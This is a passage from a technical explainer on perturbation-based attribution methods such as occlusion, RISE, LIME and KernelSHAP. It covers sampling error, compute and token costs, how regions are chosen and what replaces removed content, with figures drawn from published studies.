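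Suppose a mask keeps each region with probability one half, and the outputs of the masks that keep a certain region have a standard deviation of 0.3. The outputs for the grass in the three-region photograph vary about this much. Of 1,000 masks, about 500 keep the region. The standard error of their average, which is the typical distance between the estimate and the true score, is

0.3 / √500 ≈ 0.013

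With 4,000 masks, the error is 0.3 / √2,000 ≈ 0.007. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of masks, so reducing it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many calls. The first few hundred masks therefore improve an explanation far more than the last few thousand.

A user mostly wants to know which of two regions scores higher. Both scores come from the same masks, so part of their error cancels, and in this example the difference between them also has a standard error of about 0.013. To make a true gap of size g twice as large as its standard error, the user needs roughly

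N = 8 × 0.3² / g²

masks. A gap of 0.05 takes about 290 masks, a gap of 0.02 takes 1,800, and a gap of 0.01 takes 7,200. The most important region may stand out early while the order of the middle ranks remains uncertain at any affordable number of masks.

These figures assume that the program divides by the number of masks that actually kept the region. Dividing by the expected number, N × p, as the published RISE formula does, adds an error that depends on the score itself:

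standard error = √{ [ 0.3² + (1 − p) × score² ] / (N × p) }

With the published formula, 1,000 masks leave an error of 0.025 in the grass's score of 0.65. Counting the masks that kept each region reduces the error to 0.013 with no extra model calls. The published formula would need about 3,300 masks to reach the same error.

LIME and KernelSHAP fit a regression, so they also need enough masks to determine all the scores. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) used KernelSHAP to measure how 100 adjectives affect language models' answers. It drew 200 masks per question, only two for each score, which must leave the scores for any single question very noisy. But the study averaged over 285 questions, which reduces random error by a factor of about 17 if the estimates are independent. The effects of the ten strongest adjectives were statistically significant in all five models. A number of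 masks that is enough for such an average can be far too small to explain one answer.

A user can see the random error without a formula by rerunning the explainer with a different seed. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, did this with a random forest that uses 12 census features to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. With KernelSHAP, 1,500 masks and 40 background rows, the score for "age" typically changed by 0.0003 between runs, or about 0.03 percentage points of probability. The order of the features hardly changed either, with a median rank correlation of 0.997 between two runs, where 1 means an identical order.

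LIME with 5,000 perturbed inputs was less stable. Its rank correlation was 0.944, and its score for age, as a share of all the scores together, changed about five times as much as KernelSHAP's. Patel notes that the two methods did not use the same number of evaluations. KernelSHAP used 1,500 × 40 = 60,000 per explanation, 12 times as many as LIME. KernelSHAP also had an easy task, because 12 features allow only 4,096 masks and it drew 1,500, more than a third of them. For a photograph with 49 regions, 1,500 masks would be a far smaller share of the possible masks.

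### Measured times

In *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues timed 13 explanation methods on eight image classifiers. They used 1,000 photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, PyTorch 2.6 and a single NVIDIA graphics processor, and averaged the times over the classifiers. The table shows the three perturbation methods and three of the gradient-based methods.

| Method | What it calculates | Time per explanation |
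|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | Average gradient over noisy copies of the image | 21 ms |
| Grad-CAM | Internal feature maps weighted by their gradients | 27 ms |
| Integrated Gradients | Gradients added up along a path from a blank image | 480 ms |
| RISE | Average output over random masks | 670 ms |
| LIME | Surrogate fitted to masked superpixels | 1,488 ms |
| Occlusion | Drop in output under a moving square | 11,011 ms |

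At these speeds, explaining one classifier's predictions for all 1,000 photographs takes 21 seconds with SmoothGrad, 11 minutes with RISE, 25 minutes with LIME and three hours with occlusion.

The ranking of the three perturbation methods by speed may not hold in general, because Nishankar and colleagues do not state how many masks they used or how large occlusion's square and step were. Occlusion took 16 times as long as RISE, but with a 32-pixel step it would need far fewer calls than RISE normally does. Small differences between the fast methods also mean little. Plain gradients took 32 ms, longer than SmoothGrad, even though they need only one backward pass and SmoothGrad needs several.

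Nishankar and colleagues conclude that the slow perturbation methods yield little practical gain. Their evidence is mainly a test of whether the brightest pixel of the map falls inside a box around the object, which a random pixel passes 61% of the time. Petsiuk and colleagues' objection to such boxes also applies here. One of the benchmark's two faithfulness measures showed no difference at all between the methods, and the other gave no significant result after correction for multiple tests. RISE ranked best for stability when the image changed slightly. The benchmark shows convincingly that perturbation is slow, but it is weaker evidence that the extra time brings little practical gain.

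In Patel's experiment, one KernelSHAP explanation took roughly 2.5 seconds, even though Patel had configured the forest for fast prediction because model calls take up most of the computing time. Explaining the predictions for all 16,281 people in the test set under nine versions of the data, with three repeats each, would have required about 440,000 explanations, or nearly 13 days of computation if they ran one after another. Patel therefore explained only 120 people's predictions. The whole experiment, including the LIME runs, took 62 minutes on 12 processor cores. A sample of 120 can show typical behaviour, but Patel acknowledges that it may miss rare kinds of people entirely.

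Another way to stay within a budget is to choose which inputs to explain. Mikriukov and colleagues first estimate how uncertain the model is about each input and skip the most uncertain ones, because they found that explanations of uncertain predictions were less stable. The cost relative to explaining everything is

(calls per uncertainty estimate / calls per explanation) + share of inputs explained

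If the uncertainty estimate takes 50 calls, the explanation takes 5,000 and the user skips the explanation for 30% of inputs, the total is 0.01 + 0.70 = 71% of the calls needed to explain every input. Skipping explanations removes 30% of the calls, and the estimates add back 1%. The skipped predictions are also more likely to be wrong, so a person checking the model may want to understand them most.

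### Batching reduces the wait but not the number of calls

A graphics processor can work on many images at once. Occlusion, RISE, LIME and KernelSHAP can choose each mask without the result of the previous one, so a program can send the masked images to the model in batches. The LIME library sends ten at a time by default, so its 1,000 images make 100 batches. A batch size of 50 would reduce that to 20.

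Suppose a model takes 5 milliseconds for one image and 50 milliseconds for a batch of 50. Processing 4,000 masked images then takes 20 seconds one by one, or 4 seconds in 80 batches. The model still processes 4,000 images, and the scores are the same apart from rounding. Memory limits the batch size, and larger batches stop saving time once the processor is fully occupied.

SHAP's *Explain ResNet50 using the Partition explainer* gives an idea of the speeds this allows. It explains two photographs with up to 5,000 model calls each, in batches of 50, and the recorded run took 17 seconds. The page does not name the hardware. (A comment in the code mentions 500 calls, but the setting itself is 5,000.)

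Batching helps less when each mask depends on earlier results. Fong and Vedaldi's search, for example, takes 300 steps that must run in sequence. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) also adjusts its perturbations based on earlier responses. Such methods may need fewer calls overall, but the user has to wait for some results before sending the next inputs.

With a paid API, batching requests doesn't change how much text the model has to process. If the provider limits the number of requests per minute, sending them in parallel may not save time either.

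### Long inputs and paid language models

Providers of large language models usually charge by the token, a word or part of a word. The cost of one explanation is therefore

cost = calls × tokens per call × price per token

A longer text can raise the first two factors together. Suppose a document has d sentences of 20 tokens each, and the explainer removes one sentence at a time. Including the call for the complete document, the explanation uses 20 × d² input tokens. A document of 50 sentences takes 50,000 tokens, and one of 500 sentences takes five million, a hundred times as many. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, the two explanations cost 5 cents and $5, not counting the model's output.

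With a fixed number of random masks, the number of tokens the model processes grows only in proportion to the document's length. If 1,000 masks each keep half of the sentences on average, the model processes 500,000 tokens for the 1,000-token document and five million for the 10,000-token one. But a surrogate for the longer document would then have to estimate 500 sentence scores from 1,000 outputs.

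*Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* describes grouping tokens into phrases, sentences or paragraphs as a common way to reduce computation. If the 500 sentences form 50 paragraphs of equal length, removing one paragraph at a time takes 500,000 tokens instead of five million. The user then learns which paragraph mattered, but not which sentence in it.

Published cost estimates need checking against this formula. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) compares a model's answers by converting them into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. It assumes 200 tokens per perturbation and OpenAI's January 2025 embedding prices of 2 to 13 cents per million tokens. 50,000 perturbations would then use ten million tokens and cost $0.20 to $1.30, but the paper gives $2 to $13, which is ten times too high. Generating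 the 50,000 answers costs extra.

The number of calls also depends on the estimator. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) asked language models to classify rows of financial data and explained the results with SHAP. For loan records with 21 features and five background draws per mask, it put KernelSHAP at 5 × 21² = 2,205 calls per record. It instead used an estimator that follows four random orders of the features and needs an estimated 4 × 22 × 5 = 440 calls, about a fifth as many. But the paper also says that each order takes about twice as many masks as there are features, which would make the figure 840, or a little over a third of the KernelSHAP count. With either figure, explaining 250 such records, the number it sampled from each dataset, takes more than 100,000 calls.

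High prices per model call encourage researchers to use fewer perturbations. In *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE*, Dehghani (2025) explains language models by perturbing their prompts, with 30 perturbations in some tests and 60 in others. By the square-root law, 60 perturbations leave about nine times the random error of LIME's usual 5,000. This may not matter for a short prompt. One of Dehghani's examples, "What is the meaning of life?", has six words and so only 64 combinations of kept and removed words, while a 30-word prompt has about a billion.

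At the other extreme, *Investigating Linguistic Steering* used 57,000 calls per model for its main experiment and about 1,425,000 in total, including follow-up tests with other prompt templates and contexts. If each call used 200 tokens, that would be 285 million tokens, or $285 at the assumed price of $1 per million. The paper presents this as a one-time cost for each model, because the results show which adjectives affect that model in general and can guide the wording of later prompts.

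## Choosing the regions

An explainer gives each region one score, so its result can't be finer than the division it starts from. The division is a definition setting, because the effect of a whole sheep and the effect of its left ear are different quantities no matter how many masks are used. The division also affects precision, because small regions tend to have small scores, which need more masks to stand out from the random error.

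### Regions that are too small or too large

Suppose a photograph shows one black sheep, and the classifier gives "cow" a probability of 0.80 as long as at least half of the animal is visible and 0.10 otherwise. If the sheep is a single region, removing it lowers the probability by 0.70. If a grid cuts the sheep into four quarters and occlusion removes one at a time, three quarters of the sheep always stay visible and the probability stays at 0.80. Each quarter therefore scores zero, and the map is blank even though the prediction depends entirely on the sheep.

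Methods that remove several regions at once are less affected. A quarter changes the model's output only when exactly one of the other three is visible. LIME with equal weights therefore gives each quarter 3/8 × 0.70 = 0.26, and its Shapley value is 0.70 / 4 = 0.175. But smaller scores take more masks to estimate. If the user splits every region into four and the gap between two scores shrinks to a quarter of its former size, the same certainty takes 16 times as many masks, about 4,600 instead of the 290 in the earlier example.

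Large regions cause a different problem. If one region contains the sheep and an equal area of grass, the grass gets the same score as the sheep, and using more masks will not separate them.

In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) produced both failures by running occlusion on a tennis ball against an empty background 224 pixels wide, with square patches of 5, 17, 29, 41 and 53 pixels. When the ball was 84 pixels across, the three smallest patches left the map blank. When it was 19 pixels across, the highlighted square grew with the patch until it was larger than the ball, because a larger patch overlaps the ball at more positions. A 53-pixel patch overlaps a 19-pixel ball at 19 + 53 − 1 = 71 positions in each direction, so the highlighted area can be almost four times as wide as the ball.

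The best patch size thus depends on the size of whatever the classifier relies on, which the user usually doesn't know. In a photograph of a large white fence, even the 53-pixel patch hardly changed the probability. A blank occlusion map is therefore weak evidence that nothing in the picture matters, and the run is worth repeating with a larger patch before concluding that.

### Changing one setting at a time

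The tennis ball example was a small part of what Bansal and colleagues call the first systematic study of how explanations change with their settings. They used 1,735 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, and four classifiers that each labelled every photograph correctly. Two were ordinary versions of the networks GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. The other two had the same designs but were trained adversarially, on images with small, deliberately misleading changes, to make them less sensitive to such changes.

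Bansal and colleagues studied seven explanation methods, including occlusion, LIME, Fong and Vedaldi's Meaningful Perturbation and the gradient method SmoothGrad. They changed one setting at a time, compared the resulting maps, and scored them by insertion, deletion and localization error, which measures how badly a map locates the main object. The table gives the average similarity of the maps, measured by SSIM, which is 1 for identical maps.

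| Method and the setting that changed | GoogLeNet | GoogLeNet, adversarially trained | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, patch of 5 to 53 pixels | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Occlusion, patch of 52 to 54 pixels | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| LIME, random seed | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Meaningful Perturbation, random seed | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.95 |
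| SmoothGrad, number of noisy copies | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.98 |

Adversarial training made the maps of the two gradient-based methods much steadier, but it did not do this consistently for occlusion or LIME. Over the wide range of patch sizes, the occlusion maps became slightly more alike for GoogLeNet and less alike for ResNet-50. LIME's maps became more alike on SSIM, but not consistently on the other two similarity measures. Bansal and colleagues suggest that adversarial training protects a network against small changes to individual pixels, whereas occlusion and LIME remove whole areas. The training also lowered the two networks' accuracy on ImageNet by 18 and 19 percentage points.

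Changing the patch size by a single pixel left the occlusion maps almost the same, but the localization error varied with a standard deviation of 9 points for the ordinary GoogLeNet and 12 for the ordinary ResNet-50. That is about a quarter of the mean errors, which were 35% and 46%, although Bansal and colleagues describe it as about 10% of the mean. Insertion and deletion scores varied by only about 2 points. To locate an object, a program has to mark where the bright part of the map ends, and a slight change near that boundary can shift the outline a long way.

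Part of the variation may also come from how the maps were drawn. With a step of three pixels, a patch of 52 or 53 pixels has 58 positions in each direction, and a patch of 54 has 57. Bansal and colleagues stretched each grid of results to the full size of the photograph, so the same result could appear in a slightly different place on the map.

For LIME, they also calculated the mean insertion score over the whole dataset. This mean varied 130.5 times as much when they changed the number of superpixels as when they changed the random seed. The ratio is high partly because random errors cancel in an average over 1,735 photographs. For a single photograph, the insertion score had a standard deviation of about 0.04 across seeds. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the mean should be about 0.04 / √1,735 ≈ 0.001. Changing the number of superpixels would then shift the mean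 by about 130.5 times that, or 0.13, which is large given that LIME's mean insertion scores for the four classifiers lay between 0.38 and 0.72.

This is a rough estimate, and Bansal and colleagues do not list the superpixel counts they compared. The ratio also combines two effects, because with a fixed number of masks, using more superpixels both changes what LIME measures and increases the random error in each score.

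Because of this cancelling, a benchmark average can also be stable when the individual explanations are not. LIME's mean insertion score barely changed with the seed, but two maps of the same photograph made with different seeds had an average similarity of only 0.56 to 0.71. This variation matters to someone who needs to explain one diagnosis, because they rely on a single map.

### Grids, superpixels and smoothing

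Testing the settings of each method separately can't show why one method does better than another. RISE and LIME, for example, normally differ in their regions and masks as well as their formulas. Pihlgren and Främling took the methods apart and recombined the parts into over 300 pipelines. They explained the predictions of AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50 on the first ImageNet validation photograph of each of the 1,000 classes, and scored every pipeline by SRG.

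The regions were either cells of the seven-by-seven grid from RISE or superpixels from SLIC, which started from 49 centres to keep the two divisions comparable. The formulas included RISE, LIME, SHAP and Prediction Difference Analysis (PDA), which subtracts the average output without a region from the original output. A fifth formula, CIU, was used only with masks that removed or kept a single region, so its averages are not comparable with the others. The next table shows how the masks affected the average SRG, in per cent.

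| Masks | Number of masks | LIME | SHAP | PDA | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one region | Up to 50 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| Keep one region | Up to 50 | 14.9 | 14.9 | 14.9 | 14.9 |
| Random | 50 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| Random | 400 | 24.1 | 22.3 | 22.9 | 22.9 |
| Random | 4,000 or 8,000 | 25.8 | 24.0 | 25.6 | 25.6 |
| Nearly full and nearly empty first | 50 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
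| Nearly full and nearly empty first | 400 | 15.6 | 17.3 | 9.0 | 15.0 |
| Nearly full and nearly empty first | 4,000 or 8,000 | 18.2 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 17.8 |

LIME scored 6.8 with 50 random masks because its surrogate has 50 unknowns, 49 weights and a base value, to fit to 50 outputs. The regression can then usually match every output exactly, including the part a linear model should treat as error, and there are no extra masks to average that error out. With 400 masks, LIME had the highest score of the four formulas, so comparing LIME and RISE at 50 masks would give the opposite ranking to comparing them at 400. With 4,000 or 8,000 random masks, all four formulas scored within two points of each other.

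The regions made a larger difference than the formulas. In all these pipelines, the centre of a removed region turned into the average ImageNet colour, while pixels near the border kept part of their own colour. Pihlgren and Främling softened the edges this way with a Gaussian filter, which replaces each value in the mask with a weighted average of the values around it. The filter works on both grids and superpixels, whereas RISE's bilinear enlargement works only on grids. On the grid, the two methods gave nearly the same SRG.

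They then assigned the scores in two ways. The usual way gives every pixel the score of its region. The alternative blends the scores of nearby regions:

score(pixel) = Σ [ score(region) × M(region, pixel) ] / Σ M(region, pixel)

M(region, pixel) measures how strongly removing the region changes that pixel. If a pixel lies on the border between regions that score 0.6 and 0.2, and removing either region changes it equally, it gets 0.4. A pixel in the middle of a region keeps almost exactly that region's score. The blending needs no extra model calls. The table shows the average SRG, in per cent, with Gaussian smoothing.

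| Regions | Scores assigned to | LIME | SHAP | PDA | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Whole regions | 15.0 | 14.6 | 14.9 | 15.8 |
| Grid | Single pixels | 16.8 | 16.7 | 16.5 | 17.8 |
| SLIC | Whole regions | 17.4 | 17.5 | 17.1 | 18.0 |
| SLIC | Single pixels | 18.2 | 18.3 | 17.6 | 18.8 |

Replacing the grid with superpixels added 2.2 to 2.9 points when each region had a single score. Blending added 1.6 to 2.1 points on the grid but less than one point with SLIC, so the two improvements overlap. The choice of formula changed the result by at most 1.3 points. These differences are modest compared with the almost ten points that RISE gained from more random masks.

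These averages include both weak and good sampling plans, which is why none comes near the 25% that RISE reached with many random masks. They don't show whether SLIC keeps its lead when the masks are good. Pihlgren and Främling also didn't vary the number of regions or try hard edges, so we can't tell from their experiment how many regions to use or whether softening the edges of the removed regions helps.

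Some of the gain from blending may come from the test. SRG removes pixels, and when all pixels in a region have the same score, the program has to break the tie arbitrarily. Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*, observed a similar effect on photographs of diseased and damaged barley grains. LIME and SHAP, which score whole segments, did best when the test removed whole segments, while methods that score each pixel did better when it removed pixels. A comparison between methods that score different units should therefore use both kinds of test.

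A blended map also looks more detailed than it is, because it contains only 49 measured values and the transitions between them are interpolated. RISE's random shifts do measure positions between the cells, but Pihlgren and Främling left them out because the other formulas can't use them.

AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50 are convolutional networks from 2012 to 2015. The results may not apply to newer designs, and they are based on SRG alone.

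### Regions that follow the content

Grouping pixels by colour suits photographs of objects better than pages of text. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) used LIME to explain a ResNet-50 that sorts scanned documents into classes such as invoice, budget and form. They divided the pages into superpixels, plain grids, or boxes that text-recognition software had drawn around the writing. Agreement between runs is the average rank correlation of the scores from repeated runs, and R² is the share of the variation in the outputs that the surrogate accounts for.

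| Regions | Agreement between runs | R² | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift superpixels | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| SLIC superpixels | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Four-by-four grid | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.13 |
| Text boxes only | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| Text boxes, rest of the page as one region | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
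| Text boxes, rest of the page in a 30-by-10 grid | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

Much of the difference in agreement comes from the number of regions. A four-by-four grid has only 16 scores to estimate, and agreement fell steadily as Telnoff and colleagues divided the space around the text boxes more finely. Using more masks improved agreement however finely they divided it. A user who sees unstable scores can therefore use more masks, which takes more computation, or merge regions, which changes what the scores describe.

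The insertion and deletion figures are harder to compare across divisions, because each step of the test changes one region and a region in one division may be far larger than in another. Still, they show that a surrogate can fit well without giving a useful ranking, since treating the rest of the page as one region gave the highest R² and by far the worst deletion score.

Many pages in this collection carry an identification code that reveals their class, and earlier studies had found that networks use it as a shortcut. Telnoff and colleagues checked 60 pages, and LIME with text boxes ranked the code as the most important region on 15 of them. On those 15 pages, LIME with SLIC ranked it in the top five only 5 times, and on the other 10 its average rank was about 39. SLIC had merged the small code with the paper around it. A person who checked only the top five SLIC regions on those 10 pages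 would have missed the shortcut. The comparison includes only pages where LIME with text boxes ranked the code first, so it can't show whether SLIC ever found a code that text boxes missed.

For photographs, a neural network that outlines whole objects can replace SLIC. In *Beyond Pixels*, Knab, Marton and Bartelt (2024) used one called Segment Anything (also abbreviated SAM, but unrelated to the study by Bansal and colleagues) to make regions for LIME. They tuned four conventional segmentation algorithms to produce about 21 regions per image, so that the number of regions would not favour any of them.

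On 100 photographs, removing the regions that LIME highlighted changed the prediction 72 times with Segment Anything and 39 times with SLIC. Keeping only those regions preserved the prediction 77 and 74 times, respectively. This difference between the two tests makes sense if the classifier can recognise the object from only part of it, as with the sheep in quarters. SLIC cuts an object into several pieces and LIME highlighted at most three regions, so removing them could leave enough of the object to recognise. Replacing LIME with three newer variants changed these counts by only a few photographs, which supports Pihlgren and Främling's view that the regions matter more than the formula.

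Knab and colleagues also asked 87 people to rate the explanations from 1 to 5. Segment Anything averaged 4.16 and the next best algorithm 3.25. People probably prefer highlighted areas with familiar outlines, and the ratings don't measure whether those areas match what the classifier used. Whole-object regions can hide a mismatch. If the classifier relied only on a dog's collar and the dog were a single region, the map would highlight the whole dog.

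Their program handles this by first scoring whole objects, then splitting the most important ones into parts and scoring again, so a car might be split into doors and windows. This gives detail in the important objects without dividing the whole picture finely. It can still miss very small parts, because it discards segments of fewer than 500 pixels (about 22 by 22) and assigns any gaps to the nearest remaining segment. An identification code could be lost this way, as it could with SLIC.

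Choosing the regions takes some judgement from the user, whichever algorithm is used. Tětková and colleagues tried many segmentations of their barley grains before settling on one that consistently divided the grain into several pieces and kept the background as a single region. They show two segmentations of the same grain that lead to different LIME maps, and warn that results from separate experiments are not comparable unless the papers document settings such as the segmentation.

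Fitting segments to the content isn't always worth the effort. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification*, Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues (2025) compared eight ways to divide time series, such as recordings of hand movements or the brightness of stars. Across five datasets and four classifiers, equal-length segments did as well as or better than most of the specialised algorithms. They also conclude that the number of segments matters more than the segmentation method, although the results they present mainly compare methods.

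Unequal regions also cause a problem when a program turns their scores into a map. Suppose a superpixel of 10,000 pixels scores 0.2 and another of 500 pixels scores 0.1. If each pixel takes its region's score, the large region looks twice as important. If the program divides each score by its region's size, the small region looks ten times as important per pixel. Papadeas and colleagues recommend dividing because the scores of all points in a segment then add up to the segment's Shapley value. Dividing improved the test results for uneven segments and made practically no difference for equal ones. Tests that remove a fixed number of pixels or time points at each step naturally favor ranking regions by their divided scores. The undivided scores show which whole region mattered most.

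### Vision transformers

Vision transformers divide an image into fixed patches. *Identifying Critical Tokens for Accurate Predictions in Transformer-based Medical Imaging Models* (2025) explains models that split a 224-by-224-pixel image into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. These patches are an obvious choice of region. A seven-by-seven grid also fits them, because each cell covers exactly four patches. Superpixels cut across patches, so replacing a superpixel can change only part of a patch. SLIC's advantage over the grid therefore needs testing again on vision transformers.

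Single patches are probably too small for occlusion. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) ranked the patches of ImageNet photographs by a score from inside the transformer ViT-B/16, then masked them in the input image. Masking up to 70% of the patches, starting with the highest scores, did not reduce accuracy, but masking the lowest-scoring 70% reduced it by up to 60%. The high-scoring patches mostly showed background.

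If a network can still classify the object correctly after most of the patches are removed, removing just one will usually change the output little, and an occlusion map made one patch at a time would be nearly blank over much of the image. Larger cells or random masks that remove many patches together should work better. The experiment also gives a reason to perturb the input even when the model's internals are accessible, since the network could still classify the object without the patches that had the highest internal scores.

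### Words, sentences and table columns

In a text, the smallest practical region is usually a word. Removing "not" from "The room was not clean" reverses the meaning, so a word-level explanation can show that the model reacts to the negation. If the whole sentence is one region, the user learns only that the sentence mattered. However, removing single words often leaves ungrammatical text, and a long prompt contains hundreds of words to test.

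Recent work on language models therefore often uses sentences as regions. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) adapts LIME to prompts of about 15 to 24 sentences by deleting some sentences and joining the rest. There are still between 33,000 and 17 million possible combinations, but a regression with two dozen weights needs far fewer masks than one with hundreds. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) uses for comparison a perturbation method that replaces one sentence at a time and records how much less probable the model's original answer becomes.

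*Tokengeist* (2026) compared words and sentences directly using three attribution methods, and found that the better unit depended on the method. It traced which earlier parts of a conversation influenced the output of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 122 outputs from 20 conversations. Sentences worked better for the two methods based on attention, the weights with which a language model combines information from different words. These weights tend to peak on punctuation and other uninformative tokens, and averaging over a sentence evens out the peaks. Words worked better for the third method, AttnTrace. In one test, using words instead of sentences raised the share of true sources it found by 28 percentage points.

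The argument about computing time also applies to LIME and occlusion, but the averaging argument doesn't, because they don't use attention weights. AttnTrace repeats its calculation more times as the number of units grows, and *Tokengeist* uses sentences partly because words made it impractically slow. A user of a perturbation method could score sentences first and then score the words in the most important ones, much as Knab and colleagues split objects into parts.

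Even when each column of a table is treated as a region, someone has to decide how finely to record its values. Patel grouped numeric columns into bins and compared the resulting explanations. With three bins of equal width, KernelSHAP's scores typically moved by about 5% of their total. This reordered features in the middle of the ranking but not at the top, and some explanations moved substantially while the model's prediction hardly changed. With five or more bins, LIME's scores moved no more than they did between two runs on the same data, so a user comparing single runs could not have told the effect of binning from random error.

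## Choosing what replaces a removed region

Most models cannot run on an input with a gap, so every attribution score compares the original content with whatever the explainer puts in its place.

The explainer could instead blur the removed regions in the earlier photograph with two black sheep. If the blur is so weak that dark, woolly shapes remain visible, the classifier returns 0.50 even when both sheep are blurred.

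| Sheep kept | Original replacement | Weak blur |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| One | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Restoring the first sheep now adds 0.30 instead of 0.70, and restoring the second still adds 0.10. Each sheep's Shapley value falls from 0.40 to (0.30 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.20, although the model and the photograph haven't changed. The base value rises by the 0.40 that the two sheep lost, from 0.10 to 0.50. The occlusion scores stay at 0.10 because occlusion never removes both sheep at once. How much the replacement matters depends on which masks the method uses.

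### The options and how much they hide

| Replacement | What appears in the gap | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Constant colour | Grey, black or an average colour | Leaves an outline, and the choice of colour is arbitrary |
| Blur | A smoothed copy of the original | Reveals part of what it should hide |
| Noise | Random pixel values | Looks like nothing in a normal photograph |
| Inpainting | Content that a generative model paints to fit the surroundings | Takes time and can restore the removed object |
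| Values from other data | The same column from other rows | Can produce impossible combinations |
| Deletion (text) | Nothing, as the remaining words close up | Can break the grammar or reverse the meaning |
| Mask token (text) | A symbol that stands for a blank | Unfamiliar to models trained without it |
| Resampling (text) | A new passage from a language model | Takes many generated texts |

In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) measured how well four of these options hide an object. They located the bird in each of 1,000 photographs with a segmentation network, filled its outline using each option and used the classifier Inception-v3 to predict the species.

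| Filling | Photographs classified correctly |
|---|---|
| None (original) | 92.3% |
| Blur | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Inpainting | 8.9% |
| Noise | 4.4% |

Blur left the bird recognisable three times as often as inpainting did, and grey one and a half times as often, probably because the silhouette was still visible. Noise has the lowest figure but isn't necessarily the best replacement, because accuracy falls both when the bird's features disappear and when the noise confuses the network, and this test cannot separate the two. Some of the correct answers after inpainting may come from the habitat, since water around a gap suggests a water bird.

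The 0.50 in the sheep example is plausible. When Agarwal and Nguyen blurred 2,000 entire photographs with a radius of 10 pixels, the probability of the correct class still averaged 0.32, and for one photograph it was 0.93.

The LIME library's default for images has a similar problem. It fills each removed superpixel with that superpixel's own average colour, so removing an evenly black sheep leaves a sheep-shaped black patch. *Inpainting Insights* (Lindl, Chaves and Garreau, 2026) tested this default and seven other colour rules, including black, the average of the whole image and the average of the neighbouring superpixels. On a photograph that the classifier labelled "band-aid", LIME did not rank the band-aid first under any of the eight rules.

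### When the model reacts to the patch

A replacement that hides the content well can still mislead, because the patched image is off-distribution (unlike anything in the training data). The model's output may then reflect the unusual patch more than the missing content.

Agarwal and Nguyen show a photograph of a freight car for which the classifier gives "freight car" a probability of 0.832. Covering part of the car with a grey square lowers the probability to 0.391. Greying out scattered superpixels, mostly in the background, lowers it to 0.003, although the car is still there. Filling the same background regions with realistic content instead gives a probability of 0.898. A user who saw only the result for the greyed-out superpixels would conclude that the network depends almost entirely on the background.

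This kind of reaction distorts the importance scores. Suppose any grey patch in the sheep photograph lowers the classifier's output by 0.20, in addition to the effect of hiding the content beneath it. Occlusion then gives the grass a score of 0.20 and each sheep 0.30. The grass looks two thirds as important as a sheep, although the classifier ignores it in the intact picture.

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) measured the problem in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* by removing patches of 16 by 16 pixels from 10,000 ImageNet photographs. For the convolutional network ResNet-50, they painted the patches black. For ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size, they dropped the patches from the input, so nothing had to replace them. With a quarter of the image black, the ResNet-50 predictions that changed were already largely unrelated to the picture. With half of it black, the network's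 predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. ViT-S mostly kept its original prediction or switched to a related class.

Jain and colleagues found much the same problem with the average colour of the dataset, a random colour for each image and a random colour for each pixel as with black. Blur and very large patches both reduced the problem, but a person could still roughly tell what the fully blurred photographs showed.

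They then ran LIME with eight fill colours, made by switching red, green and blue fully on or off, and compared the top regions for all 28 pairs of colours. For ResNet-50, the lists agreed only slightly more than random lists would. Random error may explain part of this, because LIME had to estimate 196 scores from 1,000 masks. But there is no good reason to fill a removed region with cyan rather than magenta, so a map made with a single colour depends on an arbitrary choice.

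*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) groups the remedies by whether they change the replacement, the training or the network's design. Remedies that change the training show the model inputs with missing parts. When Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with half of the patches blacked out at random, the network became much less likely to change its prediction when patches were removed. LIME's explanations also became clearly better than random ones in a test that removes the highest-ranked regions, which they had not been before. However, the retraining took around 20 hours on four graphics processors and produced a new model. An explanation of that model may not hold for the one in use, unless the owner switches to the new one.

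Dropping patches inside a transformer avoids the need for a replacement but requires control over how the network runs. Using a transformer can still help a user who can only send complete images, since ViT-S was far less affected by black patches than ResNet-50. Jain and colleagues augmented their training images only with random cropping and flipping, so a convolutional network trained on images with cut-out or pasted patches might also react less strongly to black patches.

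Off-distribution inputs are a risk even when everyone is careful. Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that someone who controls the model can also deliberately exploit these inputs to make explanations misleading.

### Painting in plausible content

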